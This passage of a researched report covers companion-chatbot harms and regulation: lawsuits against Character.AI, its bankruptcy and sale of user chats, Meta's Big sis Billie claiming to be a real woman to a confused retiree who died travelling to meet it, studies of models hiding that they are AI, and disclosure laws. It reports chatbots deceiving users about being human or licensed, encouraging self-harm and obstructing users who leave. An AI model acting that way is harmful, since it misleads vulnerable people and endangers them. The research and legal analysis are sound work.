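On 8 January 2026, a day after news of the settlement with the families, Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. To enforce consumer-protection law, a state can try to show that the company misled the public about safety. It does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, the hardest question in Garcia's case.

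Kentucky first filed its complaint with passages blacked out, then revealed them in October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that the passages describe conversations from 2025 in which characters insulted users in distress and encouraged them to starve or injure themselves. The complaint says that some of those involved were children, but does not give ages for the examples. It also cites a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre about a character's hostile replies. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one direct warning.

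By 2025, before the alleged replies, the company had revised its disclaimer, added the hourly notice and introduced a separate model for minors, so these safeguards did not prevent every such reply. A few excerpts chosen by a prosecutor cannot show how often the safeguards failed. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and could not. One journalist's attempt is also weak evidence, but it is consistent with the company having tightened its filters since.

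Character Technologies has answered its critics mainly by pointing to its safeguards. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said in December 2026 that the safety of its community "has remained a priority" throughout the sale process. His statement does not address the messages Kentucky quotes, and the company does not appear to have publicly responded to each one.

Pennsylvania's case deals more directly with in-character claims. Its State Board of Medicine went to court on 1 May 2026, alleging that a character had claimed to be a licensed medical doctor. Licensing laws usually forbid people to claim a licence they do not have, even if no patient is harmed. A chatbot cannot commit that offence as a person would, so the board has to attribute the claim to somebody. The user who wrote the character, the model that produced the sentence and the company that ran the service all contributed. The company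 can reply that it told users in a notice to treat the claim as fiction. A ruling on that argument would show how much legal weight a disclaimer has when a character contradicts it.

Other states had investigated the company after Garcia sued. According to their notice, they found possible violations involving fake professionals, minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, weak age checks and misleading statements about safety. They tried to negotiate terms with the company but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

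### Teenagers' own accounts

Lawsuits describe the worst cases, so they reveal little about what most teenagers get from these apps. For a broader picture, Drexel University researchers Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 forums about generative AI, filtered them by keyword, and used GPT-4o mini to identify posters who were probably between 13 and 17, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams. They then used the same model to extract quotations and kept those that matched the original post word for word. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they grouped into 53 topics.

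Users described companions as a source of comfort and recognition, and used them to try out identities and rehearse relationships. They also wrote about being unable to stop using them, replacing friends with characters and falling behind at school. Some complained that a character had become romantic or sexual when they did not want it to, and others were upset when an update or outage changed or removed a character they were used to.

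Users felt guilt, obligation, grief or distress even when they knew the companion was artificial. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute this to the way companions respond to what the user has just said, remember or seem to remember the user's history, and come across as particular individuals. A disclaimer doesn't change any of these traits. The researchers recommend giving users control over a companion's memory, along with technical and emotional help in leaving it.

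The study cannot show how common any of this is. Its search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or trouble in daily life, and the model was instructed to prefer quotations about dependence. Teenagers who enjoyed the app without becoming attached would seldom appear in the data. The ages are also estimates. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts that the model attributed to teenagers were theirs, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that teenagers wrote.

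*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), by Namvarpour, Razi and colleagues, is smaller but focuses on Character.AI. It examined 318 posts from the app's forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for support or creative play and later described signs familiar from addiction research, such as needing more time with it, feeling bad without it and returning after they had quit. The posts come from people who felt they had a problem and chose to write about it, but they describe how a pastime became a habit, which a survey that counts hours would miss.

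### Bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny, the company said AI entertainment was costly to develop and blamed its failure to bring in enough cash on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

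The bankruptcy papers mention legal trouble as one contributor to the company's failure, alongside costs. Only about a tenth of its US accounts had a declared age under 18, though the true share was probably higher. This evidence doesn't show that lawsuits or the loss of its youngest users brought the company down. Koebler (2026) blames the economics in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, writing that the company had made its product worse for users and was still burning through cash.

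A bankrupt company sells what it owns to pay its creditors, and Character Technologies owned an archive of intimate conversations. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a 28-page notice with nine conditions for any buyer, as Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports. Four of them concern data:

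- Users must have a chance to delete their data before any sale.
- The buyer must not train models on chats beyond the uses that people validly agreed to.
- Users who opt out of advertising must stay opted out on all their devices.
- The buyer must run a privacy programme.

The other five concern the product. The states want age checks that do not rely on a typed-in birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats, safeguards for users in crisis and the removal of characters that pose as professionals. They also want an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

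The states believe that removing names from the archive would not solve the privacy problem, because people mention their jobs, homes and families in conversation and a reader could identify them from those details. The company had more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including 2.1 million belonging to people who said they were under 18. Because it relied for years on the ages users gave, the states think it has probably filed many children's chats as adults'.

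The conditions had little influence on the early stages of the sale. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge, Brendan Shannon, indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules, and he approved the rules on 4 November. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard contract the company then drew up for bidders contained none of the nine conditions. A court could still impose them when it approves a sale.

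The first bid for the app came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated the day before Character Technologies chose its offer. The judge made the company reveal that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. By then, 42 attorneys general had asked the court to reject the terms. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says that the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the chats. The archive also includes risk scores that Character Technologies gave to users it had flagged.

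The states quote Character.AI's privacy policy as saying "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". This may protect users less than it seems to. Bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy ombudsman when a company has promised not to transfer its users' data, but Bot Mutiny points out that the policy made no such promise.

The company announced the result of the auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand, the AI models and the user accounts with a bid worth more than $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million but gets no chat histories. The company denies that it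 is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats go with the app so that people can continue their conversations.

It also says that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. That meets one of the states' demands, but only for users the company knows are minors. A 15-year-old who entered a false birthday in 2023 would be in the archive as an adult, and the archive would include everything they told a character that called itself a therapist.

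As of 5 December 2026, the court had not approved either sale. The hearing has moved from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both sales around the end of the month.

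## Meta's Big sis Billie: a chatbot that said it was a person

It is unclear whether Sewell Setzer ever believed that his Character.AI companion was real, but there is much less doubt that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, believed a Meta chatbot was. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit the chatbot after it assured him that it was a real woman and gave him an address. He fell on the way and died. In the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, Horwitz (2025) reconstructed what happened from interviews with his family and the chat transcript they shared.

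### The conversation on Messenger

Wongbandue, whose friends called him Bue, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook professionally. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked him a dementia screening, but the earliest appointment was three months away. His main social outlet besides his family was Facebook, where he messaged friends in Thailand late at night.

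Big sis Billie began as one of 28 AI characters that Meta introduced in 2023. The original version had the face of the model Kendall Jenner and played a supportive older sister. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a version of Billie on Messenger, with a new picture and the same opening line. Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta created Billie itself, so it could not blame an outside author for the persona.

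Bue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot replied. The whole conversation was only about a thousand words long. He called Billie his sister, invited her to visit, and mentioned his stroke and his confusion. The chatbot's replies were flirtatious, and in one it said it had feelings "beyond just sisterly love". When he answered that they should meet first, it offered to come to New Jersey that weekend. He said he could go to her instead, and repeatedly asked whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

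On 25 March, Linda, their daughter Julie and the police failed to talk him out of the trip. He set off jogging to the station at 8:45 p.m. and fell near a university car park about half an hour later. He died on 28 March.

A man in his condition could have fallen on any errand, but without the chatbot's invitation he would have had no reason to run for a train in the dark. The transcript is strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The fact that he took a suitcase is better evidence of what he believed than any questionnaire would be.

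### Two labels and a check mark

A notice at the top of the conversation said, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of sight. The letters "AI" appeared beneath her name in smaller type. Her picture had a blue check mark next to it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. Someone who took Billie for a real woman could easily have thought the mark meant that Meta had checked who she was.

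Disclosure can fail in four ways, and three of them apply to this conversation.

| Failure | In Bue's conversation | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| There is no label | Did not occur | Adding one |
| The label is easy to miss | The warning scrolled away, and "AI" was in small type | A plain notice that stays on screen |
| The chatbot contradicts the label | "I'm REAL" | A chatbot that answers the question honestly |
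| The user cannot take in or retain the label | Confusion after a stroke | Limits on what the chatbot may propose |

Missing AI labels are mostly a problem outside companion apps. *RealityTest* (2026), a set of tests from AISI, includes a survey of 503 British adults. About 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service, where a phone call can't display a written notice.

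Inconspicuous labels like Meta's are common. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point to the notices in small type on Character.AI and Anthropic's Claude. They suspect that companies may choose small type to keep the experience immersive while technically meeting transparency rules.

When a chatbot contradicts its label, as Character.AI's therapist characters also did, users are more likely to believe the chatbot. It answers just when they want to know, and they have come to trust it as a person. Julie told Horwitz that her father would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. His repeated questions support her view, since they suggest that he had doubts and was trying to settle them.

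Still, Bue disregarded his wife, his daughter and the police, so he might also have disregarded a chatbot that told him it was an AI, or forgotten its answer by the evening. Even healthy people forget labels, as the experiments on break-up advice showed, and some never understand them. When the family opened Messenger after the fall, Julie saw at once that Billie was an AI, but Linda, a retired nurse, replied, "It's a what?" A label in larger type would not have helped her much. Banning chatbots from proposing meetings or inventing addresses would give users like Bue some protection even when every form of disclosure fails.

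### What Meta changed

Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people. It said only that Billie "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be Kendall Jenner".

Horwitz had also seen Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to an extract of the Reuters reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The rules allowed romantic conversations with children and did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real or suggesting a meeting. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them. It kept the provisions that allowed chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

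Four months after Bue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan, and Meta's characters were still telling the reporter that they were real.

Meta's rules permitted such claims, but they don't show that the company told Billie to make them. Current and former employees said the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. Two of them recalled its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining to managers that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that account, which comes from unnamed sources.

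The changes that followed were mainly for minors. Meta stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025). In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, though not Meta's general assistant (Fortune, 2025). On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). In October 2026, it let parents see the topics their children raise in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

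None of this would have protected a 76-year-old man. Within days of the Reuters story, Robert Mahari of Stanford University worried that lawmakers would concentrate on age limits and leave lonely adults exposed, in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). A Meta spokesperson said in January 2026 that the company was building new characters for adults as well as teenagers, according to Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. Meta does not appear to have announced that the new characters will disclose that they are AI when an adult asks.

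### Whether models admit to being AI

Researchers can put Bue's question to any model. They write a system prompt that gives the model a human role, ask it what it is, and count how often it answers honestly.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 models that anyone can download, from seven companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Diep had each one play a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner and a classical musician. The questions covered how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify its way of forming beliefs. None of them is directly about whether the speaker is an AI, so the test measures how often a model's answers disclose this unprompted.

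Gausen and colleagues did ask six text models outright, using 20 wordings of the question. For *RealityTest*, 784 people in 49 countries read imaginary conversations, for example with a bank or a dating match, and wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. The researchers then asked 17 text models and six speech models the direct questions from this collection. The table gives the share of replies in which the model disclosed that it was an AI.

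| Test | No human role | Human role | Order to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diep | Over 99% | 36% on average | Not tested |
| Gausen and colleagues, text | Almost 100% for most models | Under 50% for most models | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest* | 75–91% (six best models) | 8–92% in text, 10–57% in speech | 3–27% (six best models) |

Many models hide that they are AI when they are simply given a role. In one of Diep's conversations, a model playing a neurosurgeon described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations. The persona of "your older sister and confidante" might therefore have been enough to make Billie pose as a woman, without any instruction from Meta to do so.

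Disclosure rates varied widely by model and role. In Diep's test, individual models disclosed that they were AI in 2.8% to 74.2% of their replies as professionals, and larger models did not reliably disclose more often. Models disclosed 60% of the time as a financial adviser and 24% as a neurosurgeon. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and its newer GPT-5.1 in 86%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 92%, while all the Google models were near the bottom.

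The phrasing of the question affected disclosure even more than the choice of model. Only 31% of the questions were direct, and direct questions were rarer in the dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real person. Bue asked directly and more than once, which should have given him a better chance of a truthful answer than most people have. A false answer could do the most damage in the scam scenarios, yet models were less likely to disclose that they were AI there than in customer service, although the prompts for both didn't mention disclosure.

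Companies can make a chatbot more likely to disclose that it is an AI by changing its instructions. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon persona's instructions, disclosure rose from 23% to 67%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26%, and telling the model that it was role-playing lowered it to 12%. The specific instruction did not always work, and one model disclosed less often with it.

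An instruction of this kind offers little protection against a company that wants its chatbot to pass for human. When Gausen and colleagues put a similar sentence before an order to conceal, disclosure stayed below 25%. They argue that developers should instead train models to admit to being AI whenever a user sincerely asks, and that businesses using the model should not be able to switch this off. Users who enjoy a story could continue it without interruption. A character could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?" They acknowledge that this would not help people who never think to ask.

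These tests have limits. Other language models graded the replies, though they mostly agreed with human graders. *RealityTest* dates from June 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since. Most of its results come from single exchanges. In the 20-turn conversations the team tried, disclosure rose in some and fell in others.

Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, has a more basic objection to relying on disclosure. In *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025), she writes that most people already know they are talking to a machine and feel a connection anyway. She wants chatbots to stop claiming to have feelings and a life history. The month-long trial of warm chatbots supports her claim about most users. Her remedy would also have helped Bue, who did not know he was talking to a machine, because the chatbot would not have claimed to have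 an apartment and invited him there.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models have also largely stopped giving some notices. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions based on common internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each question three times and counted replies stating that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of such replies fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4%, then 7.5%, then 0.97% for 2025 models.

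The baseline is a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the mix of companies changed from year to year. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%. But the rate also fell within one company, from 16.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 to zero for GPT-4.5.

Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with disclaimers, for questions about X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin, fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still attached disclaimers to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, so the simple average across the four 2025 models is roughly 10%. There seems to be no comparable count for newer models.

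The researchers could not establish why disclaimers disappeared. Models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, but this may only be because newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include them. Sharma's team considers this combination dangerous because people can easily mistake a fluent, usually correct answer for one a doctor has checked.

There is also a case for fewer disclaimers. Suppose someone asks an assistant 100 health questions over a year, five of them urgent. If every answer opens with the same line about not being a doctor, the line cannot help her pick out the urgent five, and she will soon skip it. If only ten answers carry a warning, including those five, half the warnings concern something urgent, so each is worth reading. Gausen and colleagues cite research showing that on-screen notices lose their effect as people get used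 to them. Diep mentions an experiment in which warning people that a chatbot might be inaccurate did not reduce their trust in its authoritative answers.

The count may also overstate the decline in caution because it excluded advice to see a doctor, which is more useful to a patient than a statement that the chatbot is an AI.

This defence works only if the remaining warnings are in the right places, and they were badly placed from the start. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached disclaimers to 81% of its answers about mental health but 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Matching warnings to the danger would avoid inviting people to ignore them, as putting one on every answer would. The four models from 2025 did neither, and gave no disclaimers in answers about emergencies or drug interactions.

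## Laws that require chatbots to say they are machines

Lawmakers have begun to require companion apps to disclose that their chatbots are machines. On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is a machine if they might mistake it for a person, and to remind children every three hours. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law, which took effect eight weeks earlier, requires reminders for adults as well. Both states have since passed laws on how chatbots may behave with children, and California's new law repeals the three-hour reminder.

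### What SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how the company markets it. A system qualifies if it gives humanlike responses that adapt to the user, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots that only do customer service or certain kinds of office work, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that don't form a relationship with the user.

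Replika and Character.AI clearly fit the definition, but ChatGPT is harder to classify. The trade association TechNet, which opposed the bill, asked whether a model that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a social need, and whether remembering an earlier question counts as sustaining a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to the newer statute, that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Whether it covers them matters because most people who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant.

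| Duty under SB 243 | Whom it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | 1 January 2026 |
| Protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a crisis line | All users | 1 January 2026 |
| Warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | 1 January 2026 |
| Statement that the user is talking to AI | Known minors | 1 January 2026 |
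| Reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | Known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| Reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement | Known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| Annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Operators | 1 July 2027 |

The "reasonable person" is a legal standard, an imagined user of ordinary good sense. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply this standard, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice even if they think most people would not need it. A less cautious company could argue that the small letters "AI" under a character's name already keep a reasonable person from being misled.

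The reasonable-person standard also takes no account of a particular user's confusion. Thongbue Wongbandue believed that Meta's Big sis Billie was a woman, while his daughter saw at once that it was an AI. A court applying the standard might agree with his daughter and find that Meta owed him no further notice. SB 243 does not expressly forbid a chatbot from contradicting the notice once the company has displayed it.

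The duties to minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so they don't cover a 15-year-old who typed a false birthday. Even a child who gave the right age may never see the reminder, because it is due only after three hours of continuing conversation. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis written for the final debate, cites an estimate that Character.AI's users spend about two hours a day in the app. Even in one sitting, two hours would not trigger the reminder.

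The rules on suicide are firmer. An operator may not let a chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and it must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text service.

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. TechNet objected that this exposed companies to lawsuits over trivial faults, such as a reminder delayed by a glitch. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) had already addressed that objection, explaining that an injury in fact must be concrete. A user could not sue over a missing notice alone, but might be able to sue if the chatbot failed to give a crisis referral and the user then had a mental health episode.

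This limit protects companies from nuisance suits but also makes the duty to disclose hard to enforce. A user who already knew the chatbot was software would struggle to show that a missing notice caused harm.

### What the legislature took out

The bill originally addressed engagement as much as disclosure. The March 2025 draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Both provisions were still in the bill in July.

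| Draft of July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|
| Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | No such duty |
| Notice to everyone at the start of each conversation | Notice only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| Reminder to everyone every three hours | Reminder to known minors only |
| Regular independent audits, with a public summary | No audits |
| Report on how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | Report on the number of crisis referrals and on protocols |

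The dropped clause on engagement would have applied directly to several practices described earlier. Chai trained its scorer to predict whether users would write back, a measure of response rate, and a companion that says "before you go, I want to say one more thing" is encouraging more use. But the clause set no threshold, and a chatbot also encourages a response when it asks how a job interview went or offers to explain a second sum to a child doing homework. In its July commentary, the committee described the aim as preventing "excessive" engagement, a word the clause did not contain. A narrower version, limited for example to messages sent after a user has said goodbye, would have been easier to apply.

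Amendments made on 4 September 2025 removed the clause on engagement, the audits and most of the notices, and exempted smart speakers and some video games. Three days later Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, withdrew the backing of the campaign group Tech Oversight California, calling what remained "little more than value signaling". Her letter objected to the weaker notices and protections for minors, the new exemptions, the loss of audits, and the wait until 2027 for reports, but not to the removal of the engagement clause. California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew its support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

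The change to the reports has received too little attention. How often a chatbot brings up suicide unprompted directly measures failure. The number of referrals is hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users were in distress, if the software got better at noticing them, or if the app gained users. The judiciary committee had warned that the proposed reports might violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak, since a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law on social media reports in 2024. This warning may be why the legislature weakened the requirement, though the analysis of the September version gives no reason.

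In 2025, California mostly chose to require notices rather than regulate design. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have required companies to show that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on lobbying by technology companies.

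### Notices in New York, Utah and Europe

New York kept the reminder for all users that California dropped. The New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires an operator to state, aloud or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". The requirement has no reasonable-person test and does not depend on the user's age. The state also requires a crisis protocol. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users themselves cannot sue under the law.

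Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers only mental health chatbots. It requires them to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks, which would have mattered to Wongbandue if the law had applied to Billie. California's AB 410, a bill pending in the summer of 2025, proposed that AI systems in general have a similar duty to answer truthfully.

| Law | When the user must be told | In force since |
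|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 | Before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks | May 2025 |
| New York, companion law | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | 1 January 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

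Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot of any kind, including one that answers questions about a parcel. Its exception, which resembles California's test, applies when this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying several parts of the Act but did not propose changing the starting date of this duty.

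Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has also banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and AI that exploits weaknesses due to age or disability. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A clingy farewell that delays a user by a minute would not meet this high threshold, but a persona that talked a confused man into a dangerous journey might.

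China's internet regulator proposed more interventionist rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft required providers to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to remind users who showed signs of dependence that they were talking to a machine. It also barred emotional companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave, a behaviour De Freitas's team found in more than a third of farewells. However, providers have to monitor users' emotional state to detect dependence, and they could use the same information to keep users talking.

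Italy imposed the best-known penalty on a companion app under data protection law, in a case that did not depend on whether users knew the app was a machine. In April 2025 its data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age check.

### Whether reminders protect users

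Laws that require reminders are based on the assumptions that users forget or do not know they are talking to a machine, and that telling them makes them safer. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use health and communication technology, challenged both assumptions in 2026. They argue that most users of companion apps already know. If so, a reminder gives them no new information, and it could do harm in two ways.

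Repeated reminders could deepen isolation. Someone may turn to a companion chatbot because nobody else is available, and telling that person every three hours that it is not human may only remind them of what they lack. Reminders could also encourage disclosure. People sometimes confide in a machine because it will not judge them or tell their friends, so reminding them might lead them to confide more and become more attached. What they confide also goes into a company's archive, and the sale of Character.AI shows that such an archive can pass to a new owner.

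Michal Luria has made the same point about knowledge, and most of the evidence described earlier fits it. The claim about disclosure has less support. In studies that compared human partners with artificial ones, people disclosed about as much to each, which suggests that knowing they are talking to a machine doesn't generally make people more open. But the researchers told participants once, at the start, and did not interrupt lonely users in the middle of a conversation. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on isolation.

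Defenders of reminders can answer that the law is written for people who are more easily confused than the typical user. Young children may be unsure whether a character is alive, and a short, regular statement is an easy way to tell them. Confused adults are the other obvious group, but for them timing matters more than repetition. Wongbandue's conversation with Billie was so short that a three-hour timer might never have gone off. An honest answer when he asked whether Billie was real would have been more likely to help than any scheduled notice, which is an argument for Utah's rule.

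A reminder could also help people who know they are using software, because a warm chatbot can make them more inclined to think that AI is conscious. The wording in New York's law would not help much with this, since a user can accept that a chatbot is not human and still believe that it suffers when she leaves.

The best case for reminders is that they interrupt the conversation, largely regardless of their content. A notice that appears after three hours may be enough to make a tired teenager notice the time. California's reminder tells minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, while New York's includes only the second message. If the interruption is what helps, lawmakers could keep the suggestion of a break and drop the statement that the chatbot is not human, which worries Laestadius and Campos-Castillo.

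There appears to be no published study in which researchers randomly assigned users of a companion app to get or not get reminders that the chatbot is a machine, and then followed what they did. The closest are experiments on empathy labelled as human or machine, but most of these concern labels at the start of a short task.

A company could easily run the missing experiment by dividing users who reach the three-hour mark into four groups that see nothing, a suggestion to take a break, a statement that the chatbot is not human, or both messages. If 20% of those who see nothing leave within five minutes, detecting a rise to 25% would take roughly 1,100 people per group, and a large app might have that many in a day. Where the law requires the reminder, the company could still vary its wording. OpenAI, which added break reminders to ChatGPT voluntarily, could do the same. Finding out whether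 the reminders make people lonelier would take longer, because researchers would have to question users again after weeks or months.

New York has required reminders for adults since November 2025, while California has not. A company that does only what each state requires could also compare how its adult users' sessions changed in the two states. Only the companies hold those records. SB 243's annual reports cover crisis referrals and protocols, but not reminders or the length of conversations.

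### From notices to rules on design

Legislators acted without waiting for such evidence. On 10 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law.

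The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a child as anyone under 18. From July 2027, an operator that admits children must set four defaults that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation to the next (with some exceptions from age 16).
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use of the operator's companion chatbots is at most two hours a day.

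The operator must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from telling a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, using flattery out of proportion to the context, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These measures must also keep it from discouraging breaks or asking for gifts or purchases as a way to maintain the relationship. Among its many requirements, the law still includes periodic notices that the child is talking to AI, but it no longer sets an interval for them.

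Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. This closes much of the gap in SB 243, which relies on what an operator knows about a user's age. According to Eichen and Leong, apps will receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system, and under California's proposed rules, websites could not rely on a birthday that the user types in.

New York followed on 28 October 2026 with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) lists suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or has an actual relationship with the child, as well as flattery and encouragement of secrecy. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that the ban also covers unprompted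 questions about a child's emotions.

The ban also protects adults whose age the company has not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A woman in New York who refuses an age check should therefore get a version of Leo that neither claims to ache for her nor asks unprompted how she feels. If she proves that she is an adult, Leo may do both again. A man in Wongbandue's condition would lose the protection he most needed by passing the check.

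How well does the evidence support these rules? It is better than the evidence for reminders, but uneven.

| Rule on design | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
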